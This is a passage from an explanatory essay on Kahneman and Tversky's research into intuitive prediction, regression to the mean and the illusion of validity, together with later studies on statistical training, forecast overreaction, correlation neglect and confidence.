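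The instructor would be misled even if the psychologists were right. If praise added a point to the next landing and shouting took one away, landings after praise would still fall from 8 to an average of 7, and landings after shouting would still rise from 4 to an average of 5. To learn what praise does, the instructor would have to say nothing after some of the good landings and compare the next landings with those that follow praise. Since people usually praise good performance and punish bad performance, Kahneman and Tversky concluded that we are regularly rewarded for punishing others and punished for rewarding them.

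Kahneman and Tversky found similar mistakes in the social sciences, such as theories of why very successful businesses later decline. When two variables have the same spread, one regresses relative to the other exactly when their correlation is below 1. Regression therefore needs no more explanation than an imperfect correlation does.

### Whether statistical training helps

Kahneman and Tversky concluded from the students' answers about the flight school that "statistical training alone does not change fundamental intuitions about uncertainty". That is a broad claim to base largely on one group's answers, with no untrained group for comparison.

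In *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986) gave adults and high school students in New Jersey a 25-minute lesson, with worked examples, on why larger samples are more reliable. On everyday problems, including some about regression, the trained people mentioned chance or sample size in 64% of their answers, compared with 42% for people with no training. A one-sentence reminder of the principle had almost no effect (44%), so the trained people were not just responding to a hint about what the experimenters wanted.

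Another problem was about a businesswoman who returns to restaurants where her first meal was excellent and is usually disappointed. Only 5% of undergraduates with no statistics course suggested that the first meal might have been lucky, compared with 80% of a group of research staff, nearly all with doctorates. Those groups differ in much besides training, so Fong and colleagues also telephoned 193 men enrolled in an introductory statistics course. They called half in the first week of the semester and half in the last, and presented the call as a survey about sports. One question was why baseball's Rookie of the Year usually does worse in his second season. In the first week, 16% of answers referred to chance, compared with 37% in the last week. On two of the other questions, the course made no difference.

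So training changes how people think about regression, even when nothing reminds them of the classroom. The gains are still consistent with much of the older pessimism, however. After a semester of statistics, most students still explained the rookie's decline without mentioning chance. Fong and colleagues rated only 38% of the end-of-term statistical answers as good, so about 14% of students gave a good one, up from 2%. They also said they had deliberately avoided problems as hard as Kahneman and Tversky's, which almost nobody answers statistically. The rookie and restaurant questions asked people to explain regression that had already happened, which is easier than allowing for it in a forecast.

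Longer training may do more. Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett found in *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning* that graduate study in psychology and medicine had large effects. This makes it more striking that none of the psychology graduate students in the 1973 paper recognized regression in the flight school example.

### Correcting an intuitive forecast

Kahneman and Tversky's own remedy was a calculation. Their 1977 report, published as a paper in 1979, sets out a five-step procedure for an expert working with an analyst. For example, a publisher forecasting the sales of a new book chooses a class of similar books, finds that they sell 4,000 copies on average, and then makes an intuitive forecast for the new book, say 12,000.

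The publisher next estimates how predictable sales are. Past forecasts would be the best guide. Without them, Kahneman and Tversky suggest asking how often the publisher could tell which of two manuscripts will sell more. If the answer is 80%, doubling it and subtracting 1 gives .60, a rough stand-in for the correlation between forecasts and sales. Finally, the publisher keeps that fraction of the distance from the average:

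4,000 + .60 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800

Kahneman and Tversky acknowledged that the shortcut is crude. If forecasts and sales followed bell curves, ranking 80% of pairs correctly would imply a correlation of about .81, and the corrected forecast would be about 10,500.

Choosing the reference class can be difficult, because a new product may seem unlike anything before it. In such cases, Kahneman and Tversky recommended predicting a quantity that is easier to compare. For example, the percentage by which projects exceed their budgets is easier to compare across technologies than development costs are.

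The expert's original forecast may already have allowed for uncertainty, in which case the procedure would correct it twice. To check, the analyst can ask what share of manuscripts would have made a stronger impression and what share of books sell more than 12,000 copies. If the two shares are about equal, the forecast simply matched the impression without allowing for uncertainty. An expert might also complain that regressed forecasts almost never predict a best-seller. Kahneman and Tversky agreed, but answered that a fallible forecaster can catch a few exceptional cases only by wrongly calling many others exceptional. A publisher that earns far more from one best-seller than it loses on several failures might accept those errors, but would still need a realistic sales estimate to decide how many copies to print.

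The procedure follows from the statistics, but its usefulness depends on whether experts can judge predictability and will accept the result. In 1977 Kahneman and Tversky wrote that they had some experience suggesting it was workable, but that nobody had evaluated it systematically.

### Overreaction in recent forecasting experiments

Economists have since measured insufficient regression in experiments with many rounds and immediate feedback, which the 1973 studies lacked. In *Overreaction in Expectations* (2023), Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues had people forecast a series of computer-generated numbers. Each number depended partly on the one before it and partly on chance. The strength of this dependence, called persistence, corresponds to validity. If persistence is .20 and the last number was 10 above the average, the best forecast for the next is 2 above the average.

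An earlier version of the paper, *Overreaction and Working Memory* (2020), reports that participants saw 40 past numbers and then made forecasts for 40 rounds, seeing a new number each time. Their forecasts implied a persistence close to 1 when the true persistence was 1, but still about .40 when it was 0 and the last number was useless for prediction. In that case, after a number 10 above the average, they predicted about 4 above it, when they should have predicted the average. They overreacted more when the series was less persistent and when they forecast further ahead.

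These people did regress, unlike the group that predicted grades from mental concentration, but they regressed too little, especially when the evidence was weakest. Duffy, Hanaki and Yoo (2025), in *Overreaction in Expectations under Signal Extraction*, told participants the exact formula that generated the numbers, including the persistence, and paid them for accuracy. They still overreacted when persistence was zero, and most participants' forecasts implied a higher persistence than they had been told, so not knowing how the numbers were generated can't be the whole explanation. The officers on the Israeli selection board had likewise known the validity of their predictions but had not used it.

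Whether resemblance causes the overreaction is less clear. Economists have a formal model based on representativeness, called diagnostic expectations, in which people exaggerate what the latest news implies. When persistence is zero, the last number doesn't help predict the next one, so the model predicts no overreaction, but both experiments found some. Afrouzi and colleagues propose instead that the latest number comes to mind automatically, while recalling earlier ones takes effort.

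Fan, Liang and Peng (2024), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, found more direct signs that people forecast by resemblance. Their participants saw one month's stock price growth for an imaginary firm. Growth averaged 100 for good firms and 0 for bad ones, but it varied too much for one month to settle which kind a firm was. Participants gave the probability that the firm was good and, in another part of the experiment, forecast its growth in the next month. The two answers should be the same number, since a 70% chance of a good firm means an expected growth of 70. Yet 61% of the probabilities moved too little in response to the month's growth, and 54% of the forecasts moved too much. In 20% of the forecasts, people answered exactly 100 after a good month or 0 after a bad one, as if the firm were certain to be the kind it resembled. In another 12%, they repeated the growth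 they had just seen. Showing people their own probabilities while they made the forecasts changed little.

Whether people overreact to evidence also depends on how strong it is. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, tested 16 strengths of evidence on 500 people who began with even odds between two possibilities. People overreacted to evidence that should have raised the probability to less than about 64%, and underreacted to stronger evidence. They treated very weak evidence as twice as strong as it was. This helps reconcile the 1973 results with those of Ward Edwards, whose participants were too cautious. A chip from a bag that is 70% red is fairly strong evidence, while a counselor's five adjectives are probably weak evidence about a year's grades. Prices in sports betting and stock options showed a similar pattern.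 They moved too much when the outcome was far off and news was not very informative about it, and too little near the end.

Weak reactions to extreme evidence can be reasonable. Graeber, Roth and colleagues (2026), in *Huge If True*, had almost 900 American investors forecast how share prices would respond when companies' earnings differed from analysts' predictions. Forecasts rose steeply with small surprises and flattened out for large ones. They argue that this is reasonable when investors don't know how closely earnings are tied to a company's value. A surprise equal to 1% of the share price is believable as news about value, but one equal to 100% would imply such a large change in value that the earnings figure more likely means little. The simple regression rule, which keeps the same fraction of every score, assumes that the forecaster knows the validity. When validity is uncertain,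 an extreme score can be a reason to trust the evidence less.

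## Confidence and the illusion of validity

Kahneman and Tversky also used resemblance to explain people's confidence in their predictions. They proposed that people are more confident when their chosen outcome matches the evidence much better than the alternatives do. If a sketch of a man fits the stereotype of a librarian and of no other occupation, people are confident that he is a librarian, even if the sketch is old or unreliable.

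Kahneman and Tversky argued that people are often more confident when they have less reason to be. When several pieces of evidence agree, they resemble one outcome, so consistency raises confidence. People feel surer that a student will average a B if the student got B's in two introductory courses than if the student got an A and a C. Evidence tends to be consistent when the predictors are highly correlated. In standard units, the gap between a person's scores on two uncorrelated tests has a standard deviation of 1.41, but if the tests correlate .80, it is only 0.63. Predictors this closely correlated are redundant, so the second adds little information to the first.

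### Two B's against an A and a C

The example of the two B's and the point about redundancy need separate justifications, because the first compares students who took the same courses and the second compares different sets of predictors.

For students who took the same courses, Kahneman and Tversky relied on the normal linear model, the usual statistical tool for such predictions. It multiplies each score by a fixed weight, adds the results, and assumes that errors follow the same bell curve for every student. If the two courses have equal weight, two B's add up to the same total as an A and a C, so the predicted average is the same. The margin of error is also the same, because in this model it doesn't depend on how far apart the grades are.

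In the model, students with uneven grades are no harder to predict than students with even grades, but real students could differ from the model. Kahneman and Tversky wrote only that the intuition that uneven grades make prediction harder is incompatible with the model, and they cited no data on whether it is true of real students. The model also assumes that the accuracy of each grade is known. When it is unknown, agreement among the grades can be informative.

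Suppose two appraisers independently value a house. They are equally likely to be both careful, with errors that have a standard deviation of $10,000, or both careless, with a standard deviation of $50,000. If their estimates differ by $10,000, the odds are about 4 to 1 that they are careful. If their estimates differ by $100,000, they are almost certainly careless. The difference is evidence of how careful they are only because they did not consult each other. If one had copied the other, they would agree however careless they were.

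### Why redundant tests predict less well

The claim about redundancy concerns the multiple correlation, *R*, which is the correlation between the outcome and the best weighted combination of several predictors. Take two tests that each have validity *r* and that correlate *c* with each other, and put everything in standard units. Since the tests are equally good, the best combination weights them equally, so their sum will do. The covariance of the sum with grades is *r* + *r* = 2*r*, and the variance of the sum is 1 + 1 + 2*c* = 2(1 + *c*). The variance of grades is 1, so squaring the covariance and dividing by the variance of the sum gives the squared correlation:

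*R*² = (2*r*)² ÷ 2(1 + *c*) = 2*r*² ÷ (1 + *c*)

If two tests each have a validity of .40, *R* is .57 when they are uncorrelated and .42 when they correlate .80. Even the redundant pair therefore predicts slightly better than one test alone. A second test can never make the best prediction less accurate, however redundant it is. A redundant second score justifies a little more confidence, though less than an equally valid independent score would.

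Kahneman and Tversky stated the rule more generally, for any predictors whose validities are held fixed, and in that form it is wrong. For two tests with different validities the formula is

*R*² = (*r*₁² + *r*₂² − 2*r*₁*r*₂*c*) ÷ (1 − *c*²)

| Correlation between the tests | *R*, both validities .40 | *R*, validities .50 and .20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | .57 | .54 |
| .20 | .52 | .51 |
| .40 | .48 | .50 |
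| .60 | .45 | .52 |
| .80 | .42 | .60 |

When the two tests have unequal validities, accuracy first falls and then rises as the correlation between them increases. At a correlation of .40, the weaker test adds nothing. At .80, the best combination gives the stronger test a weight of .94 and the weaker one a weight of −.56. A negative weight makes sense if, for example, the weaker test mostly measures reading speed, which also affects scores on the stronger test but has little to do with grades. Subtracting the weaker score then removes some of the effect of reading speed from the stronger one.

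People making intuitive predictions are unlikely to subtract a score that is positively related to grades. If they average the two test scores, the average's correlation with grades falls from .49 to .37 as the correlation between the tests rises from 0 to .80. The general rule therefore holds for simple averages, and the exception makes little difference to the psychological argument. The exception doesn't affect the experiment, because the tests used there were equally valid.

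### The experiment with correlated tests

Kahneman and Tversky asked people to predict grade point averages from two pairs of aptitude tests. They described all four tests as equally good at predicting college performance, but said that one pair, creative thinking and symbolic ability, was highly correlated and that the other, mental flexibility and systematic reasoning, was not. The scores matched these descriptions. They swapped the labels for half of the participants, so the names of the tests could not explain the result.

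People were more confident when they predicted from the correlated pair (*t* = 4.80, *df* = 129, *p* < .001). This was true over the whole range of predicted grades. The range matters because correlated tests produce more extreme averages, and people may be more confident about extreme predictions. The 1972 bulletin mentions several similar studies with the same result, but Kahneman and Tversky gave no statistics for them.

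The journal article does not report the average confidence ratings, the rating scale, or how strongly the tests in the correlated pair were related. If each person judged both pairs, as the description suggests, there were 130 people, and their average difference in confidence between the pairs was about .42 times the standard deviation of those differences. That is a clear effect, but without the scale, readers cannot tell whether it was two points out of a hundred or twenty. The loss of accuracy may also have been small. If each test had a validity of .40 and the correlated tests had a correlation of .80, typical errors would be about 10% larger than with uncorrelated tests.

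The experiment also doesn't show whether people's confidence came from the correlation itself or just from seeing scores that agreed. Comparing their confidence for equally consistent pairs of scores from the two sets of tests would have helped distinguish these explanations.

### Confidence in extreme predictions

Kahneman and Tversky also found, as others had before them, that confidence follows a J-shaped curve. People are most confident when they predict outstanding success, least confident when they predict mediocre performance, and somewhat more confident than that when they predict complete failure.

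When people don't allow for regression, the predictions they are most confident in, those based on extreme scores, are also the most likely to be far off. If a student scores 2 standard deviations above the average on a test with a validity of .30, a prediction of an equally high grade will be too high by 1.4 standard deviations on average. Including chance variation, the typical error is about 1.7 standard deviations, compared with 0.95 for a student with an average score.

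But extreme evidence does justify more confidence about some questions. In the same example, the high-scoring student has a 74% chance of getting above-average grades, compared with 50% for the student with an average score. A respondent who took "How confident are you?" to mean "How sure are you that this is a good student?" would be right to report more confidence for the high scorer. The article doesn't give the wording of the confidence question, so it is hard to know how much of the J-shaped curve is an error.

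### Three definitions and an earlier story

Kahneman and Tversky described the illusion of validity differently in each of their first three accounts. In the bulletin, they emphasized that a rich and consistent impression of a person makes people feel that they understand him and can foresee what he will do. People often keep this feeling even when they know that such predictions are generally inaccurate. Kahneman and Tversky cited a 1965 study by Stuart Oskamp, in which clinical psychologists and students read a patient's case history in four parts and answered the same multiple-choice questions after each. Average confidence rose from 33% to 53%, but accuracy never reached 30%.

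In the journal article, Kahneman and Tversky used "illusion of validity" to name a tendency to "experience much confidence in highly fallible judgments". They wrote that factors that raise confidence, such as consistency and extremity, are often associated with lower accuracy. The illusion's persistence was no longer central, though they still compared it to an optical illusion, which often remains after a person knows about it.

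In *Science*, Tversky and Kahneman included the cause in the definition of the illusion, which became unwarranted confidence "produced by a good fit between the predicted outcome and the input information". This definition excludes overconfidence that comes from vanity or wishful thinking, so an experimenter has to show both that the confidence was excessive and where it came from. Oskamp's study shows excessive confidence but does not isolate its source.

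Tversky and Kahneman also wrote that people have little or no regard for the factors that limit accuracy. This went beyond their evidence, because people in the 1973 study with five sketches were less confident when they read that such predictions were usually wrong. To show that the illusion persists, they also pointed to psychologists who kept using selection interviews despite research showing that interviews predict poorly. That is weaker support, because an organization can have other reasons to interview people, such as persuading good candidates to join.

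Kahneman had coined the term "illusion of validity" nearly two decades before "On the Psychology of Prediction" was published. In a 2011 article for *The New York Times Magazine*, he recalled serving in the Israeli Army's Psychology Branch, where he helped assess candidates for officer training. He and his colleagues watched leaderless groups tackle an obstacle course and formed clear impressions of who would lead well. When they compared their forecasts with later evaluations from the training school, the forecasts were only slightly better than guesses. Yet they formed equally clear impressions of the next group of candidates and made equally definite forecasts about them.

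The comparison may have been somewhat unfair to the assessors, because the school could evaluate only candidates whom the army had admitted, and leaving out the rejected ones usually lowers the correlation between forecasts and results. But Kahneman's main point was that he believed the statistics and they still had very little effect on his confidence in individual cases.

### Feedback that hides errors

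Kahneman's unit found out that its forecasts were poor. Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth argued in *Confidence in Judgment* (1978), a paper on why the illusion of validity persists, that many people who make similar judgments never find this out about their own. Employers see how the people they hire turn out, but seldom learn how the people they rejected would have done. They also tend to count successes instead of comparing the success rates of those they hired and those they rejected.

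Suppose 80 of 100 applicants could do a job well, and an employer with no ability to judge them hires 50. About 40 of those hired will succeed, a success rate of 80%. About 40 of the 50 rejected applicants would have succeeded too, but the employer has no record of that. If training then turns half of the ten failures into successes, the observed rate rises to 90%, and the employer may attribute it to having chosen well.

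The employer's confidence in this example comes from counting real successes without a comparison group, not from a good match between applicants and an image of the ideal employee. Einhorn and Hogarth's argument therefore explains how experience can sustain overconfidence, whatever started it. It cannot explain why the assessors in Kahneman's unit remained confident in their next forecasts after learning that their earlier ones were poor.

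J. B. Bushyhead and Jay Christensen-Szalanski (1981) applied the idea to pneumonia at an outpatient clinic. Doctors there ordered chest X-rays for patients with signs linked to some cases of the disease, but not for patients with signs linked to other cases. A doctor who never X-rays the second group has little chance to discover that their signs matter.

### When people prefer redundant information

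Kahneman and Tversky's experiment suggests that people find redundant evidence reassuring, but later work points to reasons other than resemblance. In *Intuitive Theories of Information*, Jack Soll (1999) studied how people choose between returning to the same source and consulting a different one. Their choice depended on what they believed about error. People who held the most common theory distinguished a source's bias, which is the same each time, from random measurement error. They correctly thought that using different sources averages out bias, but wrongly thought that only repeated readings from the same source average out random error. They therefore preferred redundant readings when random error seemed to be the bigger problem.

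The mistake is easy to see with two scales. Let *b*² be the variance of bias among scales and *e*² the variance of random error. The average of two readings has an error variance of *b*² + *e*²/2 if both come from one scale, and *b*²/2 + *e*²/2 if they come from two. Averaging reduces random error equally in both cases but can reduce bias only when the readings come from different scales, so using two scales of equal quality is at least as good as using one. Some of Soll's participants understood this, science students more often than others. A mistaken theory of measurement can therefore lead people to prefer redundant evidence, even if that evidence doesn't resemble an outcome.

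People can also fail to notice redundancy. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019), Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann paid people to estimate an unknown number from four computer-generated signals. One group saw four independent signals. Another saw the first signal and three reports, each the average of the first signal and one of the others. This group could recover the original signals with some arithmetic and average them, giving each a weight of 25%. Averaging the four displayed numbers instead gives the first signal a weight of 62.5%, because it is part of all four.

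Many participants made this mistake or came close to it, although most had the mathematical skills to avoid it. Drawing their attention to the correlation and the underlying independent signals improved their estimates considerably. This suggests that much of the difficulty is noticing the problem.

Correlation neglect does not fully explain the 1973 result. If people had only treated the correlated tests as independent, they should have been equally confident in both pairs. They were more confident in the correlated pair, so something else must also have affected them, most likely the agreement between the scores. Enke and Zimmermann measured people's beliefs but not their confidence, so their experiment does not test that part of the argument.

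### Wrong answers and doubt

If confidence depended only on how well an outcome fits a description, changing the base rate would not affect it. De Neys, Cromheeke and Osman (2011), in *Biased but in Doubt*, tested this with 247 psychology students at the University of Leuven. In one problem, a psychologist picks Jo at random from a sample of 995 women and 5 men. Jo is 23, is finishing an engineering degree, and likes to drive around with friends on Friday nights, drinking beer and listening to loud music. The students said whether Jo was more likely to be a man or a woman, and rated their confidence from 0% to 100%.

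The prior odds that Jo is a woman are 199 to 1, so "man" is the better answer only if the description is more than 199 times as probable for a man as for a woman. The researchers chose descriptions that were only moderately informative, yet the students gave the answer favored by the base rate in just 20% of these problems. In control problems, the larger group matched the stereotype, and 95% of answers were correct. Different students saw the same description with opposite base rates, so a difference in confidence could not come from the descriptions.

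De Neys and colleagues found that students were about 10 percentage points less confident in their answers when the stereotype and the base rate conflicted. The drop was the same for wrong answers alone, and it appeared on the first problem, before students could have learned what the experiment was about. The researchers concluded that people sense their intuitive answer is questionable even when they can't say why. In earlier research, people who gave the stereotypical answer hardly ever mentioned the base rate while thinking aloud.

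De Neys and colleagues acknowledged that the drop in confidence also fits a simpler explanation. People may weigh the base rate against the description, find the description stronger, and be less sure of their answer because the base rate counted against it. Under either explanation, base rates affect confidence when resemblance stays the same, so the claim that people pay little or no attention to such factors is too strong.

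This does not mean their confidence was justified. In a follow-up with adolescents, students aged about 16 who got the first conflict problem wrong were still 67% confident on average, compared with 82% for students whose first problem had no conflict. These groups had only 22 and 28 students, but 67% is far too high for people who had just given the wrong answer. Among students aged about 13, the corresponding figures were 83% and 82%. Over all the problems, confidence fell by 4 points in the younger group and 10 points in the older group when there was a conflict.

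### A planned replication

Chan and Feldman (2024), in *Representativeness heuristic in intuitive predictions*, set out to repeat all seven main studies in the 1973 article, including the one with correlated tests. Their project is a registered report, in which reviewers assess the plan before the researchers collect data. It follows the original methods closely for five studies and more loosely for the Tom W. study and the one with five sketches. For example, respondents estimate their own accuracy instead of reading a figure that the experimenters made up.

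The plan is to recruit about 800 Americans through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. According to the *Reply to PCIRR decision letter reviews #609*, the sample could detect a difference in confidence of .16 standard deviations in the study with a paired comparison, much smaller than the .42 implied by the original statistics. Each person takes part in all the studies, in random order. One reviewer, Naseem Dillman-Hasso, worried that answering one set of problems would affect answers to the next. Chan and Feldman replied that they had found no clear order effects in similar projects and would test for them here.

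Another reviewer, Peter White, questioned the confidence ratings that Chan and Feldman had added to the study of impressions and predictions, because people may, for instance, adjust such ratings to make a good impression. Chan and Feldman answered that self-reports are standard in this field and that they had used such ratings to replicate classic findings on overconfidence. White was not fully persuaded, and notes in the *Reply to 2nd RNR decision letter reviews #609* that a successful replication might mean only that the same response biases affected the ratings both times.

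White's objection is strongest when a study uses ratings to show that people are too confident. It is weaker for the correlated tests, because exaggerating confidence about equally for both pairs would not remove the difference between them. However, a person might rate the correlated pair higher because the instructions draw attention to the correlation, and a larger sample would not fix that problem.

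The replication does not yet settle any of this. In the *Reply to 3rd RNR decision letter reviews #609*, Chan and Feldman were still describing how they would collect the data, and the 1,309 participants in their abstract come from a simulation they used to draft the analysis.
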